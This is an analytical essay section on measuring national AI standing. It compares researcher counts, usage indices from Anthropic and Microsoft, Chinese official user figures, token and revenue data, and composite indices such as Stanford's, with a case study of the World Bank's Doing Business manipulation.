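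The results also depend on which authors and conferences a count uses. A count by The Economist, which MUFG reproduces, assigns each paper to the country where its first author works. In AI the first author is often a doctoral student, while the head of the laboratory is listed last, so this rule favors countries with many students. Counting papers from a computer vision conference instead of NeurIPS would favor countries that specialize in that field.

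Some counts leave out a whole country. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) states that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". The underlying data show 220,520 in the United States and 50,460 in second-placed India. They exclude talent in China, so they support an American lead over India and Germany but not over China.

Clarivate's list does include China, though it covers all of science. In the 2026 edition, the United States had 37 percent of the places and mainland China had 21 percent (王 and 宛, 2026, *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单*). The Saudi case shows that a researcher's stated workplace can be bought, and it is much easier to fake than a first degree.

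All these counts lag behind real changes. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, most steeply in the last year. The total number working there would take years to reflect that drop, because most of those already there stay. Counts based on conference papers also miss people who join a secretive lab and stop publishing, so the United States could appear to lose a researcher who has only moved from a university to OpenAI.

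## Measuring how much countries use AI

A country can build excellent models and gain little from them if few of its people and firms use AI. Some scholars therefore think the most important measure of national standing is how much a country uses AI.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he asks them to give more weight to diffusion capacity, a state's ability to spread an innovation through its economy.

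Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can improve almost every kind of work, benefit an economy only when ordinary firms in many industries learn to use them. That takes decades and a large supply of competent engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but by Ding's account the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its industries.

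A rough formula shows why a better model can matter less than wider use:

gain = improvement in the work that uses AI × share of work that uses AI

If a country's models improve the work they are used for by 30 percent, but it uses them for only 10 percent of its work, its overall gain is 3 percent. A rival whose models improve the work by 20 percent gains 6 percent if it uses them for 30 percent of its work.

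The first objection to Ding is that, for some work, only the best model counts. An attacker with a better model may find security flaws that the defender's model misses, no matter how many of the defender's office workers use chatbots.

A lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower stays six months behind, and researchers measure ability by the length of task a model can complete. If that length doubles every year, the leader's models can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the follower's, but this rises to four times as long if it doubles every three months.

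A country that relies on foreign models can also lose access to them, as users worldwide did in June 2026 when Anthropic disabled its newest models after an American restriction.

Ding (2023) acknowledged limits to his argument, telling a US congressional commission that measures of innovation may deserve priority in assessing other sources of influence, such as prestige.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a country loses by using a slightly older model. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier and good enough for most office work, so Ding's case is strong there. It is weaker in computer security and AI research, where a few months may decide who wins.

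### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic publishes an index of how heavily each country uses its Claude chatbot for its population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age people

Anthropic scores countries by dividing their share of Claude use by their share of population, so a country with 2 percent of the use and 1 percent of the people scores 2. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The United States had the most total use, at 21.6 percent, and India ranked second even though its use per person was about a quarter of the world average.

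Because the index is built from shares, it can't show whether a country's use is growing. A country with 5 percent of the world's working-age people and 100 million of the world's 1,000 million Claude conversations scores 2. If its conversations rise to 150 million while the world's rise to 2,000 million, its score falls to 1.5, even though its people use Claude 50 percent more.

The index also covers only one company's customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the index can't measure Chinese use of AI. Chinese customers who reach Claude through resellers may count toward whichever country their connections appear to come from. Claude is especially popular with programmers, which favors countries with large software industries. A country whose people prefer Gemini will appear to use less AI than it does.

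Changes in method make it harder to compare editions of Anthropic's report. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations at a higher rate and separating ordinary chats from those in Cowork, its agent for office tasks.

### Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, whichever company makes it. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the formula:

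AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The first term comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect data. Microsoft checks whether people who used their computers for at least 90 minutes in a month visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

These are some of the results for the second quarter of 2026, from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

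| Country | People aged 15 to 64 using AI (%) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 40.6 |
| United States (21st) | 33.0 |
| Japan | 24.7 |
| Thailand | 13.4 |
| World | 18.8 |

Every step after the first adds an assumption. Where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average, which pulls the country toward the middle of the ranking. For example, a country might have half the average proportion of people sharing data, with 40 percent of those people using AI. If the world average for AI use is 20 percent, the country's blended figure is 30 percent.

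Microsoft's "share of people with a computer" is a rescaled count of computers per person, not a true percentage. The country with the fewest computers per person gets 10 percent, and countries near the top get 100.

The phone adjustment can have the largest effect. Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on a phone. If 45 percent of people use AI on a computer and 45 percent use it on a phone, this assumption implies that 1 − 0.55², or about 70 percent, use it on at least one. If the same people use it on both, the true share is 45 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect only a slight overestimate. The overestimate could be large for a country near the top of the table.

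Other choices push the figures down. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimate leaves out AI features built into other software. Microsoft put American use at 28.3 percent in the second half of 2025, but *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November survey in which about half the population used generative AI outside work. Microsoft's figure therefore seems too low, even for a country where the company has plenty of data.

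Some of the national figures are regional averages. Microsoft used one for twelve West African countries, including Niger and Nigeria, which all have exactly 10.1 percent in the country table of its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

The ranking also partly repeats what income statistics already show. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person. AI use in the United States was lower than they would expect for its income.

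### How many people use AI in China

Microsoft estimated that 16.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as in Guatemala and Peru. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, estimated that China had more than 700 million users by mid-2026, over 50 percent of the population.

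Misra and colleagues' figures imply that China has about 975 million working-age people, so a usage rate of 16.4 percent would mean 160 million AI users. The official count is more than four times as high. With a rate of 50 percent, China would have ranked third in Microsoft's first-quarter table instead of about 67th.

Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. Its data on parts of the country are thin, and its published list of AI services omits ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. The Chinese data company QuestMobile counted about 172 million monthly Doubao users in September 2025, more than Microsoft's estimate for all AI services in China six months later.

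The official figure could still be too high, depending on what counts as a user. Neither 王 nor CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026) reports how often someone has to use AI to be included, so someone who asked a chatbot a single question may count the same as someone who works with it all day. CCTV News reports that 76 percent of users ask AI questions and 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. The latter would be about 230 million people, which is closer to what matters for Ding's argument.

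CNNIC's count rose 141.7 percent in a year to reach 602 million in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Such growth is plausible for a free product that spread to phones everywhere, but officials have a reason to want a high number.

China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, called for intelligent devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration nationally by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. "Penetration" is a loose term, so an official trying to meet the target could count a phone whose AI assistant is never used, or a factory whose only AI is a chatbot on its website.

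By Campbell's reasoning, numbers tied to such a target should become less reliable as the deadline approaches. Hennessy and Goodhart's model leads to the same expectation, since a loose definition makes the numbers easy to inflate. There is no evidence that CNNIC has inflated its count, and Doubao's popularity shows that Chinese use is high. A fixed question about use in the past week, asked by someone with no stake in the target, would be a good audit.

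### Eight answers for one country

Several good surveys measure AI use in the United States, and their results for late 2025 range from about 10 percent to 78 percent. The figures below come from Allen; Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*; and the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

| What the survey counted | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI to produce goods or services | about 10 |
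| Workers who used generative AI daily in the past week | 12 |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32 |
| Workers who used generative AI at work in the past week | 35 |
| Workers who used generative AI at work at all | 41 |
| Workers whose employer uses language models, according to executives | 54 |
| Workers whose employer uses any AI, according to executives | 78 |

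The jump from 10 to 18 percent came from new wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Allen found that the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159 percent when the question changed, presumably because manufacturers that used AI only in their offices could now answer yes. Joining the two series would therefore overstate the growth in AI use.

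Weighting by employees raises the figure because large firms use AI more. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If nine firms with 10 workers each don't use AI and one firm with 910 workers does, 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the workers are at a firm that uses it.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Workers may use chatbots without telling their managers, which lowers what firms report. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes them look efficient. Executives may therefore have a reason to overcount, as China's officials do.

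None of the eight figures measures whether using AI brings any benefit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. If Ding is right about how technologies bring benefits, the share of firms that have tried AI matters much less than the share that have reorganized their work around it. No official survey measures the second share well.

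### Comparing business surveys between countries

A survey that keeps its wording is still a good guide to change within one country. Reported AI use on the Census Bureau's broader question was 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) and 24.6 percent by early October (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). The question stayed the same, so the increase is real growth in reported use.

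Comparisons between countries are much harder. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. That figure isn't directly comparable to the American 18 percent, because Eurostat surveys only firms with at least ten employees, while 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five. Eurostat also asks about a list of specific technologies, such as speech recognition, instead of AI in general.

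More than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers above an official size threshold used AI by June 2026, CCTV News reports. Allen's figures imply about 12 percent for American manufacturers, but they include firms of every size and date from half a year earlier, at the end of 2025. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a share of 40.7 percent by October 2026 among American firms with at least 250 employees, but that covers all industries. Because of these differences, neither comparison shows which country's factories use more AI.

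Even within Europe, different measures produce very different rankings. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42 percent of Danish firms used AI, the highest share in the EU, compared with only about 8 percent of Polish firms. In Microsoft's table for early 2026, the two countries are almost level, at 31.2 percent of working-age people in Denmark and 31.0 percent in Poland. The difference between counting firms and counting people can hardly explain a discrepancy this large. Microsoft's practice of blending some countries' figures with the world average may explain part of it.

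### Downloads of a country's models

Surveys and usage indices measure how many people in a country use AI, whoever made the models, while downloads, tokens and revenue measure how much a country's models are used anywhere. An Emirati who uses ChatGPT adds to AI use in the Emirates and to the reach of American models, just as an American startup that builds on Alibaba's Qwen adds to the reach of Chinese ones while counting toward American use. So the Emirates can rank first in use even though no Emirati service appears on Microsoft's published list.

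Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face estimated in 2025 that Chinese developers' models made up about 17 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, slightly more than American developers' models. Download counts are a poor measure of use inside China, where the government blocks the site. They also leave out closed models such as GPT and Claude, which aren't available for download.

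Many downloads are automatic. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, so a testing program that fetches the file every hour adds 8,760 downloads a year without anyone using the model. A company that starts 1,000 servers a day and fetches a fresh copy for each adds 365,000 a year, while another may download the model once and serve a million customers from the stored copy. Smaller models are also downloaded more because they run on ordinary computers and suit automated tests.

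A developer could inflate its download count with a simple script at almost no cost. Downloads are therefore a weak basis for ranking countries, though a large, lasting change in them probably reflects a real change in what developers are trying out.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles. In the 30 days to October 7, 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with about 85 trillion tokens, China Daily reports. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third with 55.2 trillion, just ahead of a Tencent model, and two models from the phone maker Xiaomi were in the top ten.

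These figures show that Chinese models are popular with programmers who can easily switch between companies, but they cover a small and unusual part of the market. Large firms usually buy directly from the developer or a cloud provider, and use of the ChatGPT app doesn't go through OpenRouter. Google reported handling about 1,300 trillion tokens a month across its products in October 2025, roughly 15 times what DeepSeek's model handled on OpenRouter a year later.

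Tokens also measure the volume of text, which can grow much faster than the amount of useful work. An agent typically rereads everything it has done so far at each step. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, it reads a total of

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the agent produces or collects 100,000 tokens but reads 2.55 million. A model that needs more steps for the same job will therefore rank higher.

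Low prices raise the count further, because people give cheap or free models bulk jobs they would not pay a leading model to do. Low prices also make the ranking cheap to manipulate. Moving from third place to first would take 30 trillion more tokens, which would cost about $6 million at an illustrative price of 20 cents per million. A developer buying tokens from itself would get most of that money back. Nobody has shown that any developer has done this.

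### Revenue

Comparing companies' AI income gives almost the opposite result from the OpenRouter ranking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The two findings are compatible because

revenue = tokens sold × average price

If the six Chinese companies sold as many tokens as the two American ones, a tenth of the revenue would mean they charged a tenth as much per token on average. At 20 cents per million tokens, DeepSeek's 85 trillion would bring in $17 million. A model priced at $10 per million would earn about three times as much from 5 trillion.

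Open weights widen the difference, because when an American hosting company runs DeepSeek's model for a customer, the tokens count toward a Chinese model but the host collects the payment. Chinese companies also give away their consumer apps and earn part of their money indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. Epoch AI includes this indirect income, but it is hard to estimate how much of a company's advertising income is due to AI.

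Revenue is a poor measure of use, since a company that cuts its price by 75 percent and sells three times as much earns 25 percent less. It is better evidence of how much customers value a model over its rivals, because they could have chosen a cheaper one. Revenue is also harder to fake than a token count, and it pays for the chips needed for the next generation of models. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out Google and Microsoft, so the full American lead in revenue is probably larger.

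## Indices that combine many indicators into one rank

Model scores, chips, papers and surveys of use each rank countries differently. A composite index produces a single ranking by scaling, weighting and adding many indicators into one score per country. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It treats an index as a kind of model that depends more on the builder's craft than on accepted scientific rules.

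### How builders make an index

Index builders should first define what they want to measure. The Handbook says that indices too often mix inputs with outputs. An AI index that counts both investment and the models it paid for rewards spending. If two countries build equally good models and one spends half as much, the one that spends less gets the lower score.

Index builders next have to fill gaps in the data. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks 36 countries by their AI activity, replaces a missing value with the median of all countries (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). This favors any country whose true value is below the median, so a government with bad figures does better by not reporting them. The Handbook warns that no statistical test can show whether countries are leaving out their worst numbers.

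Dollars, papers and laws can't be added until they are on one scale. Stanford uses the min-max formula:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

When an index gives the top country 100 and the bottom country 0 on an indicator, every other country's score depends on the leader's value. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China's score was about 11.5. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion for 2024, which makes China's score 8.5 on the same assumption. Chinese investment grew by a fifth, but China's score fell by a quarter because American investment grew faster.

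The last step is a weighted average:

index = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where each *s* is a scaled score and each *w* its weight. Stanford does this twice, combining indicators into groups called pillars and then pillars into the index.

Weights in a summed index act as exchange rates between indicators, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. In 2023, the United States had the highest investment and the largest number of notable AI models, 61. If both indicators had the same weight and the lowest countries were near zero on both, one extra model would add as much to a country's score as $1.1 billion of extra investment. That rate follows from the American totals for 2023 rather than from anyone's choice, and it would change if those totals did.

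For the 2024 edition of the tool, four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool used the median. According to the Handbook, a similar method, in which experts divide a fixed budget of points among the indicators, works best with at most 10 to 12 indicators. Stanford's tool had 42, though no pillar had more than 13.

The team also gave low weights to the education and responsible AI pillars because their data covered some countries poorly, although it considered both subjects important. The Handbook cautions that weighting by data quality favors whatever is easy to count. Still, a low weight for education was sensible because the pillar's only two indicators both measured AI degree programs taught in English, which excluded programs taught in languages such as Chinese or Korean.

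### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose an index ranks two countries on chips, papers and use, with scores already scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Chips | Papers | Use | Index, equal weights | Index, chips doubled | Index, use doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.550 |
| Country B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.525 | 0.650 |

With equal weights the countries tie. Doubling the weight on chips puts A well ahead, and doubling the weight on use puts B ahead. If the weights add up to 1, A's lead is

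0.8*w*(chips) − 0.4*w*(papers) − 0.4*w*(use) = 1.2*w*(chips) − 0.4

A therefore wins only when chips count for more than a third of the index. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, and the Handbook points out that they can hide a lack of evidence for the weighting.

Changes that look technical can also break the tie. If the builder multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, A gets 0.565 and B gets 0.519, because B's very low score on chips pulls down the product. If A stops reporting its use of AI and the builder fills the gap with the median of 0.5, A's index rises from 0.633 to 0.700.

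Even adding another country can change the order. Suppose the lowest country has no chips, and a newcomer joins the index with twice as many chips as A. Min-max scaling then cuts A's chip score to 0.5 and B's to 0.1. With equal weights, A now scores 0.467 and B scores 0.600, although neither country's number of chips, papers or users has changed.

### Totals or figures per person

Index builders also have to decide whether to divide by population. In Stanford's 2023 ranking by totals, the United States came first with 70.06 points, ahead of China with 40.17 and Britain with 27.21. In its per-person ranking, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

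Totals suit questions about power, because training a frontier model takes the same number of chips whatever the country's population. Per-person figures are better for judging how well a country uses what it has, or how much AI activity there is around a typical citizen.

Many indices mix totals and rates. Stanford's ranking by totals includes some rates, such as the growth of AI hiring and the concentration of AI workers. On its economic competitiveness sub-index, Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, scored 26.25, and China, with 1.4 billion, scored 27.09. Scores this close don't make sense as a comparison of either totals or rates.

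### Four AI indices compared

The best-known AI indices measure different things. Tortoise, a British news company, ranks countries by AI investment, innovation and implementation. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) measures how ready economies are to adopt AI.

| Index and edition | Countries | Indicators | Weights | Typical data |
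|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 | 36 | 23 | Set by staff, adjustable by users | Papers, patents, models, investment |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 83 | 122 | Set by Tortoise | AI data mixed with general figures such as research spending |
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | 188 | 40 | Equal for each of three pillars | Government policy, technology sector, data and infrastructure |
| IMF, 2023 | 174 | about 29 | Equal for each of four areas | Internet access, skills, innovation, regulation |

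The current edition of Stanford's index uses fewer indicators than the previous year's 42, according to AI Spectrum India. Stanford HAI planned another update by the end of 2026. Oxford Insights has extended its index to 195 governments.

These are the results for six countries. The IMF publishes scores from 0 to 1 instead of a ranking.

| Country | Stanford rank | Tortoise rank | Oxford Insights rank | IMF score |
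|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 23 | 0.64 |
| Singapore | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.73 |
| South Korea | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.73 |
| India | 3 | 10 | 46 | 0.49 |

Stanford's index ranks India third and the IMF's ranks it 46th, and both results can be right because they measure different things. Stanford mostly counts totals, and a country of 1.4 billion people produces many papers and software projects. The IMF looks at conditions such as internet access and schooling, where India's average is low. Oxford Insights ranks China 23rd, but its index mainly measures what a government is equipped to do, so the rank is not a judgment of China's models.

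Headlines tend to report a country's rank without saying what the index is for. A minister can then choose among four rankings of "AI", and India's minister would naturally quote Stanford's.

### Points for publishing a document

Governments can raise some indicators simply by publishing something. Until 2024, one of the four parts of Oxford Insights' government pillar depended only on whether the country had a national AI strategy. With equal weights throughout, a published strategy was worth

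100 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3 points

In the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, only 5.4 points separated Singapore in second place from Britain in fifth. Most leading countries already had a national AI strategy, so the points awarded for having one mainly affected the order lower down, where a government could climb many places by publishing a strategy, without hiring engineers or buying computers.

Stanford's 2024 edition had three policy indicators: whether a country had a national strategy, how many AI laws it had passed, and how often its legislators mentioned AI. British legislators mentioned it most in 2023. Mentions in a debate about banning AI would count as much as mentions in a debate about funding it. If every pillar and indicator had the same weight, each of the three would be worth up to 4.2 points, more than the 2.3 points between seventh and tenth place.

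Tortoise has a category for government strategy, which includes spending commitments as well as plans. The IMF's index is harder to change with a new policy document. For regulation, it relies on broad ratings of how effective the government is and how well the law adapts to digital business, which such a document is unlikely to change much.

A composite index adds the promises in a country's AI strategy to its achievements as if they were the same kind of thing. Publishing a strategy can be useful, and counting strategies is a fair way to find out which countries have one. Prabhakar and colleagues treat such documents more carefully. They score what a country's policies provide on paper, keep computing power and economic size out of the score, and don't treat a written commitment as proof of results.

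### When the method changes

The 2025 edition of Stanford's index uses data for 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*). Indian newspapers celebrated the country's new rank. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reports that India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third, and Britain from sixth to fifth.

However, the previous edition had ranked India fourth and Britain third for the same year, 2023. Stanford had since changed the indicators and recalculated past rankings.

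| Country | 2023, as first published | 2023, recalculated | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Britain therefore fell two places or rose one, depending on which 2023 figure one uses. The recalculated figures are the right ones for measuring change because they use the same method for both years. But the revision alone moved each country three places, which is as much as many governments could hope to gain from years of policy.

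The same problem affects comparisons between the United States and China. Republic World (2025) gives their new scores as 78.6 and 36.95, a gap of about 42 points. The gap in the previous edition was 30. Readers can't tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from a wider American lead and how much from the new set of indicators.

A Chinese index that ranks 46 countries on 41 indicators shows the American lead over China shrinking. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, produces it with Peking University. Science and Technology Daily reports that the lead fell from 22.0 points in 2023 to 20.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025, when the United States scored 78.4 and China 60.5.

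The institute still puts the United States first by a wide margin, and it acknowledges that China trails in computing power and highly cited conference papers and that the gap in venture investment has widened, so its result is hard to dismiss as national pride. The choice of subjects may help China somewhat, since one of the index's five dimensions is international cooperation, which has no pillar of its own in Stanford's tool. The two indices use different scales, so the size of the lead in points can't be compared between them.

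### The Doing Business affair

The distortions described so far came from honest choices or from the countries being ranked. The best-documented case of insiders manipulating an index is the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company.

Chile fell from 34th to 57th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking between the 2014 and 2017 editions, mostly under a left-wing president. In January 2018 the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologized to Chile and suggested that politics might have influenced the changes in method that lowered its rank. He soon withdrew the suggestion and resigned. An outside audit found no evidence of deliberate bias, but the changes had made Chile's business climate look much worse than it was.

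In 2020 the bank suspended the report because of irregularities in the data for two other editions. That December it published its own review, which included corrected ranks.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank hired to investigate, explained in September 2021 how this had happened. In the autumn of 2017, the draft of the 2018 edition had China falling from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their rank, and the bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, but instead changed some of China's answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by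 about a point out of 100, which restored it to 78th place.

The investigators found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that the country replaced Jordan as the most improved. The bank also sold advice to governments that wanted to reform, including China and Saudi Arabia, so it earned money from countries it was grading.

Who was responsible is still in dispute. WilmerHale attributed the pressure over China to aides of the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said she had never pressured him. In October 2021 the IMF's board found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in her post.

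The bank closed Doing Business the day it released the investigators' report. Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It publishes detailed data and methods so that outsiders can repeat the calculations, and it surveys companies as well as lawyers and other experts. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and efficiency instead of one overall rank, which reduces the gain from altering any one answer. Journalists can still average the scores into their own league table.

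AI indices have had no known scandal of this kind, and far less money depends on them, but the case shows which safeguards to look for. Outsiders should be able to recalculate the score from published data, and the organization that publishes the rank shouldn't sell advice on how to raise it.

### How governments respond to being ranked

Governments react to rankings. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments became more likely to make human trafficking a crime once an annual American report began grading their efforts against it. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), they and Rush Doshi found that the Doing Business ranking had a similar effect on business regulation.

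India shows both the benefit and the risk. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a goal of reaching the top 50 in Doing Business, and India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of its reforms, such as a new bankruptcy law, applied to the whole country. But the index collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so officials had reason to focus on those two cities.

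In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett checked Doing Business against surveys of companies. They compared the times it gave for tasks such as getting a construction permit with the times firms reported. The two were only weakly related, and firms in the same country reported very different waits. A government could therefore improve its rank by changing the written rules without changing how long many firms waited.

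### How precise a rank is

Ranking countries makes even small differences in their scores look meaningful. *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings* (Bjørn Høyland, Karl Moene and Fredrik Willumsen, 2012) re-estimated several well-known indices, including Doing Business, with a statistical model that gives each country's score a margin of error. The highest and lowest scores were clearly different, but the margins of many countries in between overlapped so much that their order meant little.

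Stanford's index has the same weakness. In the top ten listed by AIgazine, the countries from fourth to tenth place are within 1.7 points of one another. If each score had an independent standard error of one point, two countries would have to be about 2.8 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, so no difference among those seven countries would be significant.

A single indicator can easily cause a change of that size. If all 23 indicators had equal weight, a 39-point rise in a country's scaled score on one of them would add 1.7 points to its overall score. In the Chinese index, Britain's score for AI venture investment rose by almost 35 points in one year. Stanford's researchers acknowledge that an unusual year can distort a country's position and have proposed averaging over three or five years.

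### When an index is worth having

Defenders of composite indices argue that these indices gather scattered data in one place, are easier to understand than dozens of separate figures, and get the attention of politicians who would not read a table of patents. The Handbook lists these advantages alongside the dangers without settling the debate.

The case for indices as a way of gathering data is strong when the publisher releases the individual indicators as well as the total score. Fattorini and colleagues let users download Stanford's data and set their own weights. Anyone who distrusts the ranking can still use the figures on investment or models. Fattorini and colleagues say the other three indices don't make all their data public, but those indices compete with theirs.

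An overall rank can be trusted somewhat if it holds under reasonable changes of method. The United States comes first in Stanford's, Tortoise's, Oxford Insights' and the Chinese institute's rankings, despite their different weights and indicators. It doesn't lead in Stanford's per-person ranking or on the IMF's measure, so the finding applies to total AI activity. India's third place doesn't meet this standard because it comes from a single edition of one index.

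Whether an index prompts useful reform depends on what it counts. A government that cuts the time needed to register a company helps people even if it acted only to improve its ranking, as long as most firms can actually register faster. Training more engineers to rise in an AI index is also useful, but publishing a strategy to gain points and never funding it improves only the country's rank.
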